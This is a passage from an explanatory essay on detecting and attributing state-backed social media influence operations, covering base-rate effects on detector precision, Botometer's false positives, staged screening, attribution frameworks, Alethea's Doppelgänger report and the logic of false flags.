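Even the extraordinarily good detector in the last column is wrong about half the time when one account in 10,000 belongs to an operation.

### Do published error rates hold on a whole platform?

The 10% false positive rate comes from matched controls, which are harder to tell from operation accounts than typical users are, so the platform-wide rate might be much lower. If it were 1%, the detector with 85% recall would have a precision of 7.8%. At 0.1%, a hundredth of the published rate, precision would be 46%, so more than half of alerts would still be false.

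A threshold chosen on one population may not suit another. When Tian and Rizoiu applied a cutoff chosen on Reddit to Twitter, it flagged 99% of the organic accounts there.

Some tests use more realistic proportions. Liu, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Information Operations Users via Behavioral and Language Patterns*, ran detectors on five of the campaigns for which Seckin's team had collected controls. The Egyptian set has 219 operation accounts and 242 controls. The Chinese one has 537 operation accounts and 28,445 controls, so about one account in 54 belongs to the operation. One of the methods asked a large language model, with no training examples, whether a user's posts came from an operation:

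| | Egyptian set | Chinese set |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Recall | 86% | 66% |
| Precision | 69% | 12% |
| False-positive rate (worked out from the rows above and the size of the sets) | about 35% | about 9% |

The model distinguished the two kinds of account better in the Chinese set and flagged a much smaller share of the organic users. But its precision there was far worse, because there were so many more organic users to flag. Anyone comparing the two results by AUC would have wrongly concluded that the Chinese alerts were more trustworthy.

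Liu's team built a better detector, which combines a model of when users post with a language model's analysis of what they write. On the Chinese set, it reached 84% precision at 47% recall, which corresponds to a false-positive rate of about 0.17%. On the imaginary platform, its precision would be about 21%. The false-positive rate is uncertain because the test data contain roughly 54 operation accounts and 2,845 controls, and only about five controls were wrongly flagged. The team also set the threshold using labelled accounts, which nobody has when a new operation begins.

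This kind of test is routine in other fields. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a benchmark for detecting fraudulent websites, scores models at base rates from 0.05% to 5%, and every model performed worse as the base rate fell.

### The Botometer studies

Research on bots shows what happens when people skip this arithmetic. Botometer, a tool from Indiana University, scores how much a Twitter account resembles an automated one. Hundreds of studies used it, often counting every account above a chosen score as a bot. Detecting bots is a related but different problem, since a bot may not work for a state and many operation accounts are run by people. But this research is the best record of what researchers found when they went back and examined the flagged accounts.

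Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, collected daily Botometer scores for 4,134 accounts over three months in 2019. They chose easy cases, including members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and openly declared bots, and added accounts from Botometer's training data. The AUC was 0.85. They then resampled the data so that 15% of the accounts were bots, a published estimate for Twitter. The AUC stayed the same, because it does not depend on the proportion of bots. But at a threshold of 0.76, which an earlier study of German politics had used, only 59% of the flagged accounts were bots, and the tool missed 80% of the bots. For German politicians and bots, only 24% of the flagged accounts were bots, and the tool missed 90% of the bots.

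These figures apply when 15% of accounts are bots, 150 times the base rate on the imaginary platform. At one in 1,000, a tool with the error rates that gave 59% precision would have a precision of about 0.8%.

The scores also changed. Over the three months, 27% of the newly collected bots and 7% of the German politicians scored above the threshold on at least one day and below it on another. Running the same study a week later could have produced a different list.

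In reply, Botometer's creators suggested that some of the German politicians' accounts really were partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians who had scored above the threshold and found one with a partly automated account, which also posted the politician's Facebook posts on Twitter. Most of the other accounts had hardly been active. Botometer's creators also released a new version that addressed some of the criticisms.

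Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, checked accounts that Botometer had flagged in real use. A published study had reported that the share of bots among the followers of German political parties rose from 7.1% to 9.9% during the 2017 election campaign. Repeating the procedure in 2019 with the same threshold, Gallwitz and Kreil got 51.8%, or 270,572 supposed bots. They read the posts of 109 of these accounts, taken at regular intervals from the list, and found no bots. More than a fifth of the 109 had tweeted only once, including a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account.

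They also obtained the list from a study of vaccine tweets in which Botometer had flagged 197,971 accounts. Of 121 that they could examine, 116 were people or organisations with no sign of automation, including a paediatrician in California and a Canadian society for the history of pharmacy. At least two people were in the data because they had retweeted an appeal that mentioned vaccinations and sought a blood donor for a sick dog. The other five used some automation, but not to spread claims against vaccines.

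Gallwitz and Kreil go further than this evidence allows when they write that the best guess for the number of bots following the German parties is zero. Even if a sample of 109 accounts contains no bots, up to about 3% of the full list, or some 7,000 accounts, could still be bots at the 95% confidence level. They were also looking for automation, so a covert operator typing posts by hand might have passed as an ordinary person. But two research teams that had set out to use Botometer and checked its output got similar results. One found no bots among 500 accounts, although Botometer had flagged 29 of them. The other checked 68 flagged accounts and found that 67 belonged to people.

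Botometer does much better on some kinds of fake account. In *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces* (Yang, Singh and Menczer, 2024), a version of Botometer marked 75% of 1,420 Twitter accounts with AI-generated profile pictures as likely bots. Critics and defenders agree on the remedy, which is to label accounts by hand in the setting under study. *Social Bots* (2023), a practical guide that recommends Botometer, still describes this as the most accurate approach. Botometer now serves mostly as an archive. It supplies stored Twitter scores and calculates new ones from data that the user provides, according to Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api* page.

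### Combining several signals

Investigators rarely rely on one alert. Suppose an account shows three signals, each 20 times more common among operation accounts than among organic ones. It posts only during office hours in a foreign capital, publishes through a scheduling app, and shares links within minutes of a group of other accounts.

If the signals are independent, meaning that within each group an account with one is no more likely to have the others, their likelihood ratios multiply:

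- One signal: 20 ÷ 999 gives odds of 0.02, a probability of about 2%.
- Two signals: 400 ÷ 999 gives odds of 0.4, about 29%.
- Three signals: 8,000 ÷ 999 gives odds of 8, about 89%.

Three moderate clues can thus turn a remote possibility into a strong case, but only if they are independent. A press officer who runs an organisation's account from her desk will post in office hours, use a scheduling app and share an agency's stories as they come in, all because she is at work. If the three signals always occur together, the second and third add no evidence, and the probability stays at about 2%.

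Real cases usually fall between these extremes. An analyst should count only how much each new signal adds given the ones already counted. If the scheduling app is only three times as common among operation accounts once the office hours are known, and the shared timing adds a factor of 1.5 after that, the combined likelihood ratio is 20 × 3 × 1.5 = 90 and the probability is about 8%.

Tian and Rizoiu's Reddit test is a real example of this dependence. Their detector scored accounts on the hours and days at which they were active. The organic accounts it wrongly flagged had a median weekday-to-weekend ratio of 4.0, compared with 1.1 for those it did not flag. The researchers suggest that ordinary institutions keep schedules like an operation's. If so, the suspicious hours and days have the same ordinary cause.

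Adding signals can even make detection worse. When Tian and Rizoiu added posting pace to posting times, the AUC fell by 0.12 to 0.18. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, reports that a combination of several detectors had a false-positive rate 9.4 times that of one of its components. When 1% of images were fake, the combination's precision was 13%, compared with 57% for that component alone.

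Published reports can overlap in the same way, because many of them repeat somebody else's attribution. Three organisations naming the same state provide three pieces of evidence only if each investigated independently. If they all relied on one investigation, a reader who counts their reports as independent evidence will become very confident on the basis of that one investigation.

### Links in a chain

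Extra signals can strengthen a claim, but each additional claim in a label makes the whole label less certain. An investigator might be 90% sure that a set of accounts belongs to an operation, 80% sure that a particular company runs the operation if the first claim is right, and 70% sure that the company was working for a state if the first two are right. The probability that all three claims are right is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%.

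Imagine 1,000 published labels resting on evidence of this quality:

- About 100 would accuse organic accounts.
- About 180 would name the wrong company.
- About 216 would name the right company but wrongly say that it was acting for the state.
- About 504 would be right throughout.

Each step sounds likely in a report, so a reader could easily assume the conclusion is too. A label that named only the company would be considerably safer, because it depends on two steps and would be right 72% of the time.

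Strong evidence for the later steps of an attribution cannot make up for weak evidence at the first. If the only evidence that the accounts belong to an operation is an alert with a precision of 4.5%, the same 80% and 70% for the later steps leave the full claim with a probability of about 2.5%. Each later percentage also has to be conditional on the earlier steps being true. An investigator who bases the 70% on the company often working for the government is using evidence about its clients in general, and still has to consider whether this particular job was for a private client.

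### Screening in stages

Platforms can reasonably reply that no competent team publishes raw alerts. A detector flags accounts for closer review, other checks shorten the list, and people with access to private data make the final decision. Each step raises the base rate for the next.

Suppose the detector's alerts on the imaginary platform go to a coordination check that passes 80% of operation accounts and 1% of organic ones. Investigators who can see logins and devices then confirm 90% of the operation accounts that reach them and wrongly confirm 1% of the organic ones.

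| After this step | Operation accounts | Organic accounts | Share belonging to the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Detector | 850 | 99,900 | 0.84% |
| Coordination check | 680 | 999 | 40% |
| Investigators | 612 | 10 | 98% |

The reply works, and a process can start with a detector whose alerts are 99% wrong and still reach conclusions that are 98% right. The order of the steps also saves a great deal of labour. At five minutes each, reading all 100,750 alerts would take one person more than four years, but the investigators have only 1,679 accounts to examine. However, the process misses 388 operation accounts.

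Yang's team measured this kind of improvement on Twitter. Generated faces of the type they studied always have their eyes in the same place, so the researchers first looked for profile pictures with eyes in those positions. This test caught at least 99% of known examples. When they applied it to 254,275 users sampled from one day's tweets, it flagged 1,181 accounts, or 0.46%. Two of the researchers then examined those pictures and agreed that 54 were highly likely to be generated, or 113 if they counted the merely likely ones. By this standard, at least 90% of the automatic flags were wrong. But the share of generated faces was about 215 times higher among the flagged accounts than in the full sample, and there were few enough pictures for two people to check by eye.

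The calculation in the table assumes that the 1% rates hold for organic accounts that earlier steps have wrongly flagged. Those accounts are not typical, because a newsroom that the detector wrongly flags will probably look coordinated as well. If the coordination check passed 10% of the organic accounts that reach it and investigators wrongly confirmed 5%, the final list would contain 612 operation accounts and about 500 organic ones, a precision of 55%. Investigators who know that an account was flagged may also lean towards confirming it. A platform could measure these rates by adding known organic accounts that resemble operations to its investigators' queue.

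Judging whole networks has real advantages, since one odd account may be a coincidence and fifty odd accounts with the same habits rarely are. In Tian and Rizoiu's tests on unseen actors, IOHunter and another detector that compares accounts with one another outscored all four published detectors that judge each account alone. The weaker of the two scored 0.70 and the best of the four 0.65. (The researchers' own detector, which also judges accounts singly, did about as well as IOHunter.)

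But the base rate problem also applies to groups. Suppose the 1,000 operation accounts form ten networks, and the same platform has 10,000 organised groups of ordinary users, such as fan clubs, campaigns and newsrooms. The starting odds that an organised group is an operation are again about 1 to 1,000. On Telegram, Tian and Rizoiu measured how often channels published in the same ten-minute periods, with 1 meaning no more often than their weekly routines would produce. A group of channels with ties to Iranian outlets scored 1.48, as did a cluster of cryptocurrency advertisers. Synchrony is good evidence that a group is organised, but by itself it is little help in judging whether the group is an operation.

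Private data can be much stronger evidence than anything visible from outside. If 40% of an operation's accounts log in from a device that investigators have already tied to the operation, and one organic account in 100,000 does, the likelihood ratio is 40,000. A single match then raises the probability that an account belongs to the operation from 0.1% to about 98%. However, the rate among organic accounts is hard to know. Twitter's mistake about the 228 Venezuelan accounts involved a signal of this type, an obscure phone provider that turned out to be less distinctive than the company had thought.

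The reply therefore holds only for platforms that carry out every screening step. An outside group with a public detector cannot see login data, and a ministry that reacts to a profile notice within an hour has skipped the screening. Readers of a label need to know how many steps came before it and what their error rates were.

### Estimating the base rate

Nobody knows the base rate. *Thinking Taxonomically about Fake Accounts* (2020) describes the prevalence of fake accounts as "unknown even to the platforms", and the share working for states is even harder to establish. Takedown totals count only the operations that somebody caught. The base rate also depends on which accounts are being checked. Among accounts using a hashtag that an operation is pushing, one in ten might belong to it, even if the share across the platform is one in 10,000.

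Estimates for the wider category of bots have also been disputed. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023) describes a field with uncorrected factual errors and findings that seem impossible to reconcile, and mentions the public argument over how many bots were on Twitter before Elon Musk bought the company.

Counting a detector's alerts does not establish the base rate. Gallwitz and Kreil point out that the best threshold depends on the base rate, so a researcher who picks a threshold and reports the share of accounts above it has already assumed the answer. The 15% figure in Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's test has this weakness because, according to Gallwitz and Kreil, it came from an earlier version of Botometer, whose results nobody had checked by hand.

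If R and F are known, there is a correction. *Estimating the Prevalence of Deception in Online Review Communities* (2012) subtracts the false-positive rate from the share of items flagged and divides by the difference between recall and the false-positive rate:

base rate = (share flagged − F) ÷ (R − F)

The detector on the imaginary platform flags 10.075% of accounts, and (0.10075 − 0.10) ÷ (0.85 − 0.10) gives 0.001, the right answer. But the method requires an almost impossibly precise value of F, the false-positive rate. If F were really 10.1% and the researcher believed it was 10%, the estimate would be 0.23%, more than twice the true value. If F were really 9.9%, the estimate would be negative. The correction is useful for reviews, where deception may be common, but it is of little use when false alerts outnumber true ones a hundred to one.

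A better way to estimate the base rate is to draw accounts at random and investigate each one thoroughly. If the base rate is 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 accounts has a 37% chance of containing no operation accounts. A sample of 10,000 would contain about ten, and finding exactly ten would put the base rate between roughly 0.05% and 0.18%. That range is wide but would be enough for most purposes. The precision of the detector with 47% recall would be between 2% and 8%, so its users would know that nearly all its alerts were false.

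Sampling from the alerts takes less work, because operation accounts are more common there. Investigating 2,000 of the 100,750 flagged accounts should turn up about 17. But this leaves out the 150 operation accounts that the detector missed. They are scattered among 899,250 unflagged accounts, so a sample of 2,000 of those would probably contain none. Estimates made this way are therefore lower bounds. Yang's team describes its estimate of 0.021% to 0.044% of active accounts as a lower bound for this reason. *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (2024) used a different detector on about 15 million profile pictures and got 0.052%, which is reassuringly close.

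Both figures measure the use of generated faces, and the accounts that Yang's team studied were largely engaged in scams, spam and unexplained amplification. Estimating how many accounts work for states would require the same sampling but much more investigation of each account, and in practice only a platform has the login and device records for that. The investigators would also have to be extremely accurate. If ten accounts in a sample of 10,000 belonged to operations and the investigators mistook one organic account in 1,000 for an operation account, they would count about 20, and the published base rate would be twice the real one.

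## From a flagged network to a named state

Suppose screening has produced a list of 600 accounts that almost certainly belong to one operation. Investigators still don't know who runs it, and the evidence used to flag the accounts may not help. That evidence comes from comparing operation accounts with ordinary users, whereas naming a state requires comparing possible operators with each other.

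Suppose the accounts post only in Moscow office hours, a habit that is 100 times as common in Russian operations, and 80 times as common in Iranian operations, as among ordinary users. The habit is strong evidence that the accounts are Russian-run rather than ordinary, but only weak evidence for Russia over Iran, with a likelihood ratio of 100 ÷ 80, or 1.25. An analyst who started out thinking the two countries equally likely, with no other suspects, should now be about 56% sure that it was Russia.

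### Who can see which evidence

Pamment and Smith divide the evidence into technical, behavioural and contextual types. Technical evidence consists of traces such as logins and payments. Behavioural evidence concerns how the operators work, and contextual evidence concerns what they post, when, and who benefits. Any of it can come from public sources, a company's private records or secret intelligence, and nearly all of it has more than one possible cause:

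| Evidence | Who can see it | What else would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared logins and devices | The platform, or a government with a warrant | A shared office, a mobile carrier, a VPN |
| Domain records and web hosting | Anyone | Customers of the same cheap hosting company |
| Payments and contracts | Banks, payment processors, police, sometimes leakers | Unrelated work for the same client |
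| Posting times and methods | Anyone, though platforms see more | Offices in the same time zone, contractors with the same tools |
| Messages, timing, beneficiaries | Anyone | Sincere supporters, or another state with the same aim |
| Intercepts and informants | Intelligence agencies | An informant who lies, an official who boasts |

Operators can also plant most of these deliberately.

Public technical evidence is often weaker than it looks. In *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations*, Smith, Pamment and colleagues (2026) examined fondfbr.ru, the source of a false story that Ukraine had forcibly deported children to Spain. The site is registered to a "Private Person" through a cheap Russian registrar, shares its IP address with about 1,700 other sites, and gets a free security certificate from Let's Encrypt roughly every 90 days. The researchers treat these as possible signs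 of concealment but concede that harmless sites can have them too. I think the evidence is weaker still, because an ordinary Russian site could easily have all four. Let's Encrypt certificates have long expired after 90 days, so the regular renewals show little more than that somebody kept the site running. The useful fact, that the site belongs to a foundation Yevgeny Prigozhin set up, was already public.

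Analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, had better evidence when they looked for websites that kept the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik available in Europe after the EU banned them in 2022. They started with addresses that RT's own accounts promoted. They counted a site as part of RT's network only if it matched on at least two technical indicators, such as an IP address and a Google Analytics tracking number, which sends a site's visitor statistics to a particular account. Some of the sites relied on ns1.rttv.ru, a server belonging to RT, which an unrelated site would not do. The analysts also did not need to prove that RT is connected to the Russian state, because that connection is public.

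Payment records are among the clearest evidence of who controls an operation, because money is harder to disguise than content. Outside researchers can rarely get them and depend mostly on platforms. Pamment and Smith describe the usual arrangement, in which a platform warned a few trusted research teams about a coming takedown and suggested evidence they could use, but withheld the technical data behind its own conclusion. The teams then tried to corroborate the attribution from public material and did not always succeed. Because the platform had suggested where to look, their agreement with it was not fully independent evidence. When governments publish attributions, they sometimes redact so much that a well-supported attribution looks weak.

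### What posting schedules reveal

Posting times are among the easiest evidence for an outsider to collect, and Tian and Rizoiu tested how well they identify an operator. Their models used only the time of each action and whether it was a post, a reply or a repost. They trained one model on the Internet Research Agency's Twitter accounts, without any labelled Reddit accounts, and tested it on 96 Reddit accounts belonging to the agency and about 160 ordinary Reddit users who posted similar amounts.

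The models that used posting schedules ranked the agency's accounts above those of ordinary users with an AUC of 0.90 to 0.94. The best model that used the text of posts scored 0.98 when trained and tested on Reddit, but 0.81 when trained on Twitter and tested on Reddit. The agency changed what it wrote to suit each audience, but its staff kept the same working hours.

Most of the models' performance came from the hours at which accounts posted, which alone gave an AUC of 0.85 or 0.92, depending on the type of model. The agency's accounts posted mainly during Moscow office hours on both platforms, and those writing in English kept almost the same hours as those writing in Russian. The number of posts was misleading because the agency's accounts posted more than ordinary users on Twitter but less on Reddit. A model that relied on volume alone therefore ranked Reddit accounts mostly backwards,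 with an AUC of 0.125.

All of this concerns detection. To find out whether a schedule also identifies an operation, Tian and Rizoiu built a model of each operation's habits, which predicts an account's next action and the length of the gap before it. They built a similar model of ordinary users. An account's score is the average, over all its actions, of

log (probability of the action under the operation's model ÷ probability under the ordinary users' model)

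Each operation's model ranked accounts from every other Twitter operation above ordinary users, with AUCs from 0.96 to 1.0. The model of the Venezuelan operation, for example, was very good at detecting Iranian accounts. The models were much worse at ranking their own operation's accounts above another operation's, with AUCs from 0.24 to 0.80. The lowest AUC came from the Venezuelan model, which, when given one Venezuelan account and one from Russia's Internet Research Agency, scored the Russian account higher about three times out of four.

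This odd result arises because the formula has ordinary users in the denominator, so an account can get a high score simply by being very unlike them. A Russian troll may differ from ordinary users in much the same way as a Venezuelan one, only more so. The model detects organised work, which all these operations have in common, but is little help in identifying which organisation did it.

Posting hours have the same weakness. A model trained on Iranian accounts' hours found the agency's Reddit accounts nearly as well as the model trained on the agency itself (0.79 against 0.86 for one type of model, and 0.88 against 0.91 for another). Tehran's clocks are half an hour ahead of Moscow's, and Istanbul, Riyadh and Nairobi share Moscow's time. The simpler type of model could not properly tell two Russian organisations apart, and rated the GRU's accounts as more like the agency's than the agency's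 own. The failure of the Reddit cutoff on Twitter showed that scores were not comparable across platforms either.

Schedules can still help an analyst who already has a short list of suspects. When Tian and Rizoiu trained models on labelled accounts from two operations, posting hours separated all six pairs of operations, with AUCs of at least 0.91. For the agency and Iran, the simpler model's AUC rose from 0.52 to 0.91. This method needs an archive for each suspect and, like X-Troll's campaign classifier, always picks one of them. The archives also cover different years and kinds of work, which may explain some of the differences in timing. When the researchers compared two Russian networks, matching accounts by the types of post they made reduced the gap between the networks' typical waiting times from 62 minutes to 18.

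Operators' habits also change. In the Chinese archive, an account's six busiest hours contained about 55% of its activity up to 2017 and nearly all of it by 2020. Models of the gaps between posts could distinguish accounts active up to 2017 from those active in 2019 with an AUC of 0.83. An analyst who relied on the old pattern could easily mistake the later accounts for another operator's.

### Connections between operations

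Investigators who know who runs one network often try to attribute another through its connections to the first. This is reasonable if the networks share a server or a bank account, but riskier if they only interact or post about the same things. In Tian and Rizoiu's Telegram data, channels connected with Iranian news agencies posted in step with one another only about 1.08 times as often as with matched outsiders. For a group of channels that promoted one another, the ratio was 1.81. News that everyone in the region was following probably explains much of the Iranian group's timing.

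A 2023 study led by Pennsylvania State University looked for connections between whole governments by combining the retweets, quotes, replies and mentions that passed between different states' accounts in Twitter's archives. It reported "intentional, strategic interaction amongst thirteen different states". *Investigating State-Backed Information Operations* (Lee, 2025) lists Russia with Iran and Cuba with Venezuela among the pairs.

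However, two operations that post about the same war will interact by chance, just as ordinary users do. Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025) therefore added ordinary users as a comparison in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*. They took 26 campaigns and the controls that Seckin's team had collected, and examined retweets and replies between states separately from signs of coordination, such as using the same links or retweeting the same source within ten seconds.

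For retweets and replies, they gave each account a suspiciousness score:

score = (share of the account's retweets or replies that went to the other state) × (its retweets or replies to that state ÷ that state's original posts)

An account that directs five of its ten retweets to a campaign with 20 posts scores 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. If it made 5,000 retweets, and five went to a campaign with 10,000 posts, it would score 0.0000005. The formula thus gives little weight to chance overlap when both the account and the campaign are very active.

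None of the 197 tests against ordinary users was significant, although on a map of the raw totals several pairs of states seemed to be working together, including Qatar with Egypt and the United Arab Emirates. For Qatar's pairing, the p-values were 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large nearly half the time. Egypt and the Emirates broke off relations with Qatar in 2017, and some of the replies may well have been insults, which the 2023 method would have counted as interaction.

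The reanalysis removes the main support for the 2023 claim, because ordinary users discussing the same subjects were just as connected. Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, went further and told Lee that "no country or state is coordinating with other states", but the test does not support so strong a claim. The data included only 29 Qatari accounts and 11 from Bangladesh, so few that the test could have missed a real effect, and officials who plan together in private need not retweet each other.

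### Grading an attribution

Two frameworks are meant to make analysts explain how they got from the evidence to a named actor. Pamment and Smith wrote one for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga, and a European partner centre. Microsoft adapted it in *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023). Both use technical, behavioural and contextual evidence. Microsoft's version leaves out classified sources and relies mostly on public data, sometimes supplemented with the company's own records. The NATO version also covers whether naming somebody is lawful and proportionate.

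They differ most in how they express doubt. Microsoft uses low, moderate and high confidence, with definitions taken from American intelligence practice. High confidence generally requires high-quality information, while moderate confidence means that the information is plausible but not good enough or not sufficiently corroborated. Smith and colleagues include a table of scales that gives "high confidence" as 60 to 79 percent and "very high" as 80 to 100 percent. The table lists Microsoft's levels with the same numbers, although Microsoft's paper has no percentages and no "very high" level.

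The quality of the evidence for a claim is different from the probability that the claim is true. For example, a statistician can be highly confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Readers of a public attribution mostly want to know the probability that it is correct, and an attribution labelled "high confidence" on the NATO scale could be wrong two times in five.

The NATO framework also grades how far a state is involved, using a spectrum that Jason Healey, a cyber policy scholar, devised for cyberattacks. At its lowest two stages, the government forbids the activity and tries, with more or less success, to stop it. The other eight are not legal tests, but they are much more precise than "Kremlin-backed":

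| Stage | The government's part | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| State-ignored | Knows about the operation and does nothing | Official awareness without action |
| State-encouraged | Encourages it as a matter of policy | Officials repeat its messages |
| State-shaped | Gives some support and coordinates informally | Officials and operators sit on the same boards |
| State-coordinated | Coordinates outsiders and helps them, often secretly | Contracts, shared information, technical help |
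| State-ordered | Has outsiders run it on the government's behalf | Proof of direct command |
| State-rogue-conducted | Officials run it without approval | Proof that nobody sanctioned it |
| State-executed | Runs it directly | Government staff and resources |
| State-integrated | Runs it directly, using government staff and resources | Much the same as for state-executed |

"Foreign-directed" fits the stages from state-ordered upwards, with some doubt about rogue officials. State-coordinated is a borderline case, and state-encouraged and state-shaped fall short.

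In January 2026 Smith and colleagues tested the framework on real cases. The most detailed case covered claims about corruption in Ukraine and drew on more than 130,000 messages posted between July and December 2023. From these, analysts had picked out 86 clusters of at least six messages pushing the same theme. They found Telegram channels that reposted identical content within one to three minutes, fake Ukrainian news outlets, and 11 accounts that left 19 comments matching templates from a channel called Digital Army of Russia. Smith's team concluded with at least 80% confidence that the Russian state had "shaped" or "coordinated" the operation.

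The evidence of organised pro-Russian activity is good, but the attribution to the Russian state has problems. The analysts had selected the clusters partly because their messages agreed with Kremlin propaganda, and Smith's team then counted that agreement as evidence of Russian state involvement. Clusters selected this way would show that agreement whoever wrote the messages. Ukrainians rank corruption among their chief concerns, so some of them presumably make similar complaints. The comment templates link the 11 accounts to a Telegram channel, but a patriotic volunteer could use a template as easily as a contractor.

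Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they had no payment records or contracts. They say that much of the evidence for the state-coordinated stage is visible only to people with such private data, so the upper half of their conclusion rests largely on inference. They also call 80% "high", although it is "very high" in their table, and they conclude that the operation is somewhere between state-shaped and "state-directed", although "state-directed" is not a stage on the spectrum. I don't think these slips are serious, but they show how hard it is to use a precise vocabulary consistently, even for the people promoting it.

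### Doppelgänger, link by link

Doppelgänger is a long-running Russian operation best known for cloning the websites of real newspapers. In October 2026 Alethea, an American company that sells tools for tracking online threats, reported a new wave of it aimed at elections in the United States, Israel and France. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) states the attribution with high confidence. The attribution is a good example of a well-supported label, though the links supporting it vary in strength.

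**The accounts are fake.** The operators opened more than 50 accounts on 6 and 7 September 2026. These accounts posed as Israelis and French voters, and each posted once between 7 and 9 October, in synchronised waves. More than 1,000 other accounts then spread the posts. Nearly all of these lacked a profile picture and had a handle made of a first name, a surname and four random characters. All those that Alethea sampled were created within the same eight and a half hours on 5 October.

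**The accounts work together.** The spreading accounts quoted the original posts without adding any text, under unrelated conversations about celebrities, politics and sport. Alethea calls this technique "Invisible Ink" because a keyword search will miss an empty post. They produced about 80 quote-posts a minute. I can't think of a fan club, however well organised, that would do this.

**The same people run the websites.** Links in the posts passed through 16 throwaway domains, a single page that screened visitors, and a single redirect server before reaching clones of Israel's Walla and France's *Le Parisien* and *Le Point*. The two French clones were registered seven seconds apart on 12 May 2025, and the Israeli one 90 minutes later. Many posts also carried the same picture as the article they linked to. Coincidence is a very poor explanation for such specific connections between the assets.

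The weakest step in the attribution is the claim that the people behind the network are Doppelgänger's operators. Alethea lists four matches with earlier waves: the empty quote-posts, the chain of redirects, the choice of newspapers and the bulk registration of domains. All four are similarities of method, not shared servers or accounts. Researchers had publicly described much of the method by 2024, so an imitator could have learned it, and Alethea notes that commercial vendors sell parts of it, including the bulk accounts and cloned sites. The content makes an unrelated imitator less likely. One fake *Le Parisien* article had President Macron admitting that losing cheap Russian gas had made European industry less competitive, and few customers other than Russia would pay for that.

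Alethea sensibly gave little weight to X's location labels, which placed most of the accounts spreading the campaign in Turkey, a country the network was also attacking. An analyst who trusted the labels alone could have accused the Turkish government. Alethea also points out that the campaign seems to have started on 7 October, Vladimir Putin's birthday. That is almost no evidence of Russian involvement, because 7 October is also the anniversary of the Hamas attack on Israel and so an obvious day to start a campaign about Israel.

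**Doppelgänger belongs to two Russian companies.** In September 2024 the US Department of Justice published an affidavit that included internal papers from one of them, the Social Design Agency. *Doppelganger* (2024), by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, describes one of these papers, a proposal for an information project in Israel and among American Jews meant to influence the 2024 US presidential election. According to DomainTools, a firm that tracks internet infrastructure, the other company, Structura, appears to have registered the domains and run the redirects.

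**The companies work for the Russian state.** The Justice Department attributed Doppelgänger to the two firms, acting at the direction of Russia's Presidential Administration, and the United States and the EU both imposed sanctions. Alethea's *Stormkiller*, an earlier report, described the Social Design Agency only as "suspected" of working at the government's behest. The 2024 documents are strong evidence of the firms' relationship with the government at that time. An analyst who applies them to October 2026 has to assume that the relationship continued, which is likely, and that nobody else commissioned this wave.

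A reader might be 99% sure that the accounts and sites form one operation, 90% sure that it is Doppelgänger, 97% sure that Doppelgänger belongs to the two companies and 95% sure that they were working for the state this time. The whole label would then be about 82% likely to be correct. The percentages are only illustrative, but most of the doubt comes from identifying the operation as Doppelgänger, which rests on resemblance. A server or a payment that connected the 2026 sites to the earlier ones would strengthen the case more than another thousand fake accounts.

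All of this comes from Alethea, which sells a monitoring platform. The web page introducing the research, *Operation Doppelgänger*, invites readers to request a briefing on their organisation's risks. Outsiders can no longer check much of the evidence, because X had suspended so many accounts by 10 October that only about 38,000 of an estimated 150,000 quote-posts were still visible. A second company, ClearSky, found the same Israeli clone and also attributed it to Doppelgänger. הטוני (2026), in *נחשף*, reports that ClearSky documented at least 76 fake articles on the clone between May and October 2026. ClearSky's findings support the link between the site and fake accounts on X, but they are hard to reconcile with Alethea's claim that the operators had held the cloned sites in reserve for 17 months until the October wave.

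## False flags, false fronts and borrowed accounts

The possibility of an imitator weakens the link between the October 2026 wave and Doppelgänger, and it affects every likelihood ratio that investigators use to name a state. Investigators estimate how common a sign is among each suspect's operations from past cases, most of which were operations that weren't imitating anyone. But operators who know what investigators look for can run a false flag, an operation built to look like someone else's work, by deliberately leaving another state's signs.

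### What imitation does to the odds

Suppose 80% of state A's operations set up their accounts in a certain odd way, and 1% of other operations do so by coincidence. The likelihood ratio is 80% ÷ 1%, or 80. Now suppose another 9% of the other operations copy the setup. It then appears in about 10% of them, and the ratio falls to about 8, although state A has changed nothing.

In general, let r be the share of A's operations that show the sign, q the share of other operations that would show it by accident, and s the share that copy it:

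likelihood ratio = r ÷ (s + (1 − s)q)

The table assumes that before finding the sign, an analyst thought there was a 10% chance that A was responsible.

| Other operations that copy the sign | Likelihood ratio | Chance that A is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 90% |
| 1% | 40 | 82% |
| 2% | 27 | 75% |
| 9% | 8 | 47% |
| 20% | 4 | 30% |

The ratio halves when 1% of other operations copy the sign. Even if the sign never occurs by accident, the ratio cannot exceed r ÷ s, which is about 9 when 9% of other operations copy it. An analyst who finds a perfect match that appears nowhere else can therefore rule out coincidence, but the sign may still have been forged.

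Combining several signs strengthens an attribution less than it seems to, because a forger can copy several at once. Suppose three independent signs each appear in 80% of A's operations and, by accident, in 1% of others. Multiplying their likelihood ratios (80 each) gives 512,000. If 9% of the other operations copy all three signs, the true ratio is about 5.7, which is lower than for one sign alone. A's real operations show all three signs only about half the time (0.8³ = 51%), while the forgeries always do, so a complete set can be a reason to suspect forgery.

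State A can also react by dropping the habit. If only 5% of its operations still show it, compared with 10% of other operations, the likelihood ratio is 0.5, and finding the habit becomes mild evidence that A was not responsible.

### What is hard to fake

The most useful question about a clue is therefore how much it would cost an outsider to produce. This is a rough ranking, with the cheapest evidence first:

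| Evidence | What makes it cheap or costly to fake |
|---|---|
| Claims of responsibility, slogans, a persona's name | Anyone can type them |
| Followers, mentions, lists of supposed partners | Other people create them, whatever the accused does |
| Language traces, posting hours, apparent location | The forger has to keep up the act for the whole operation |
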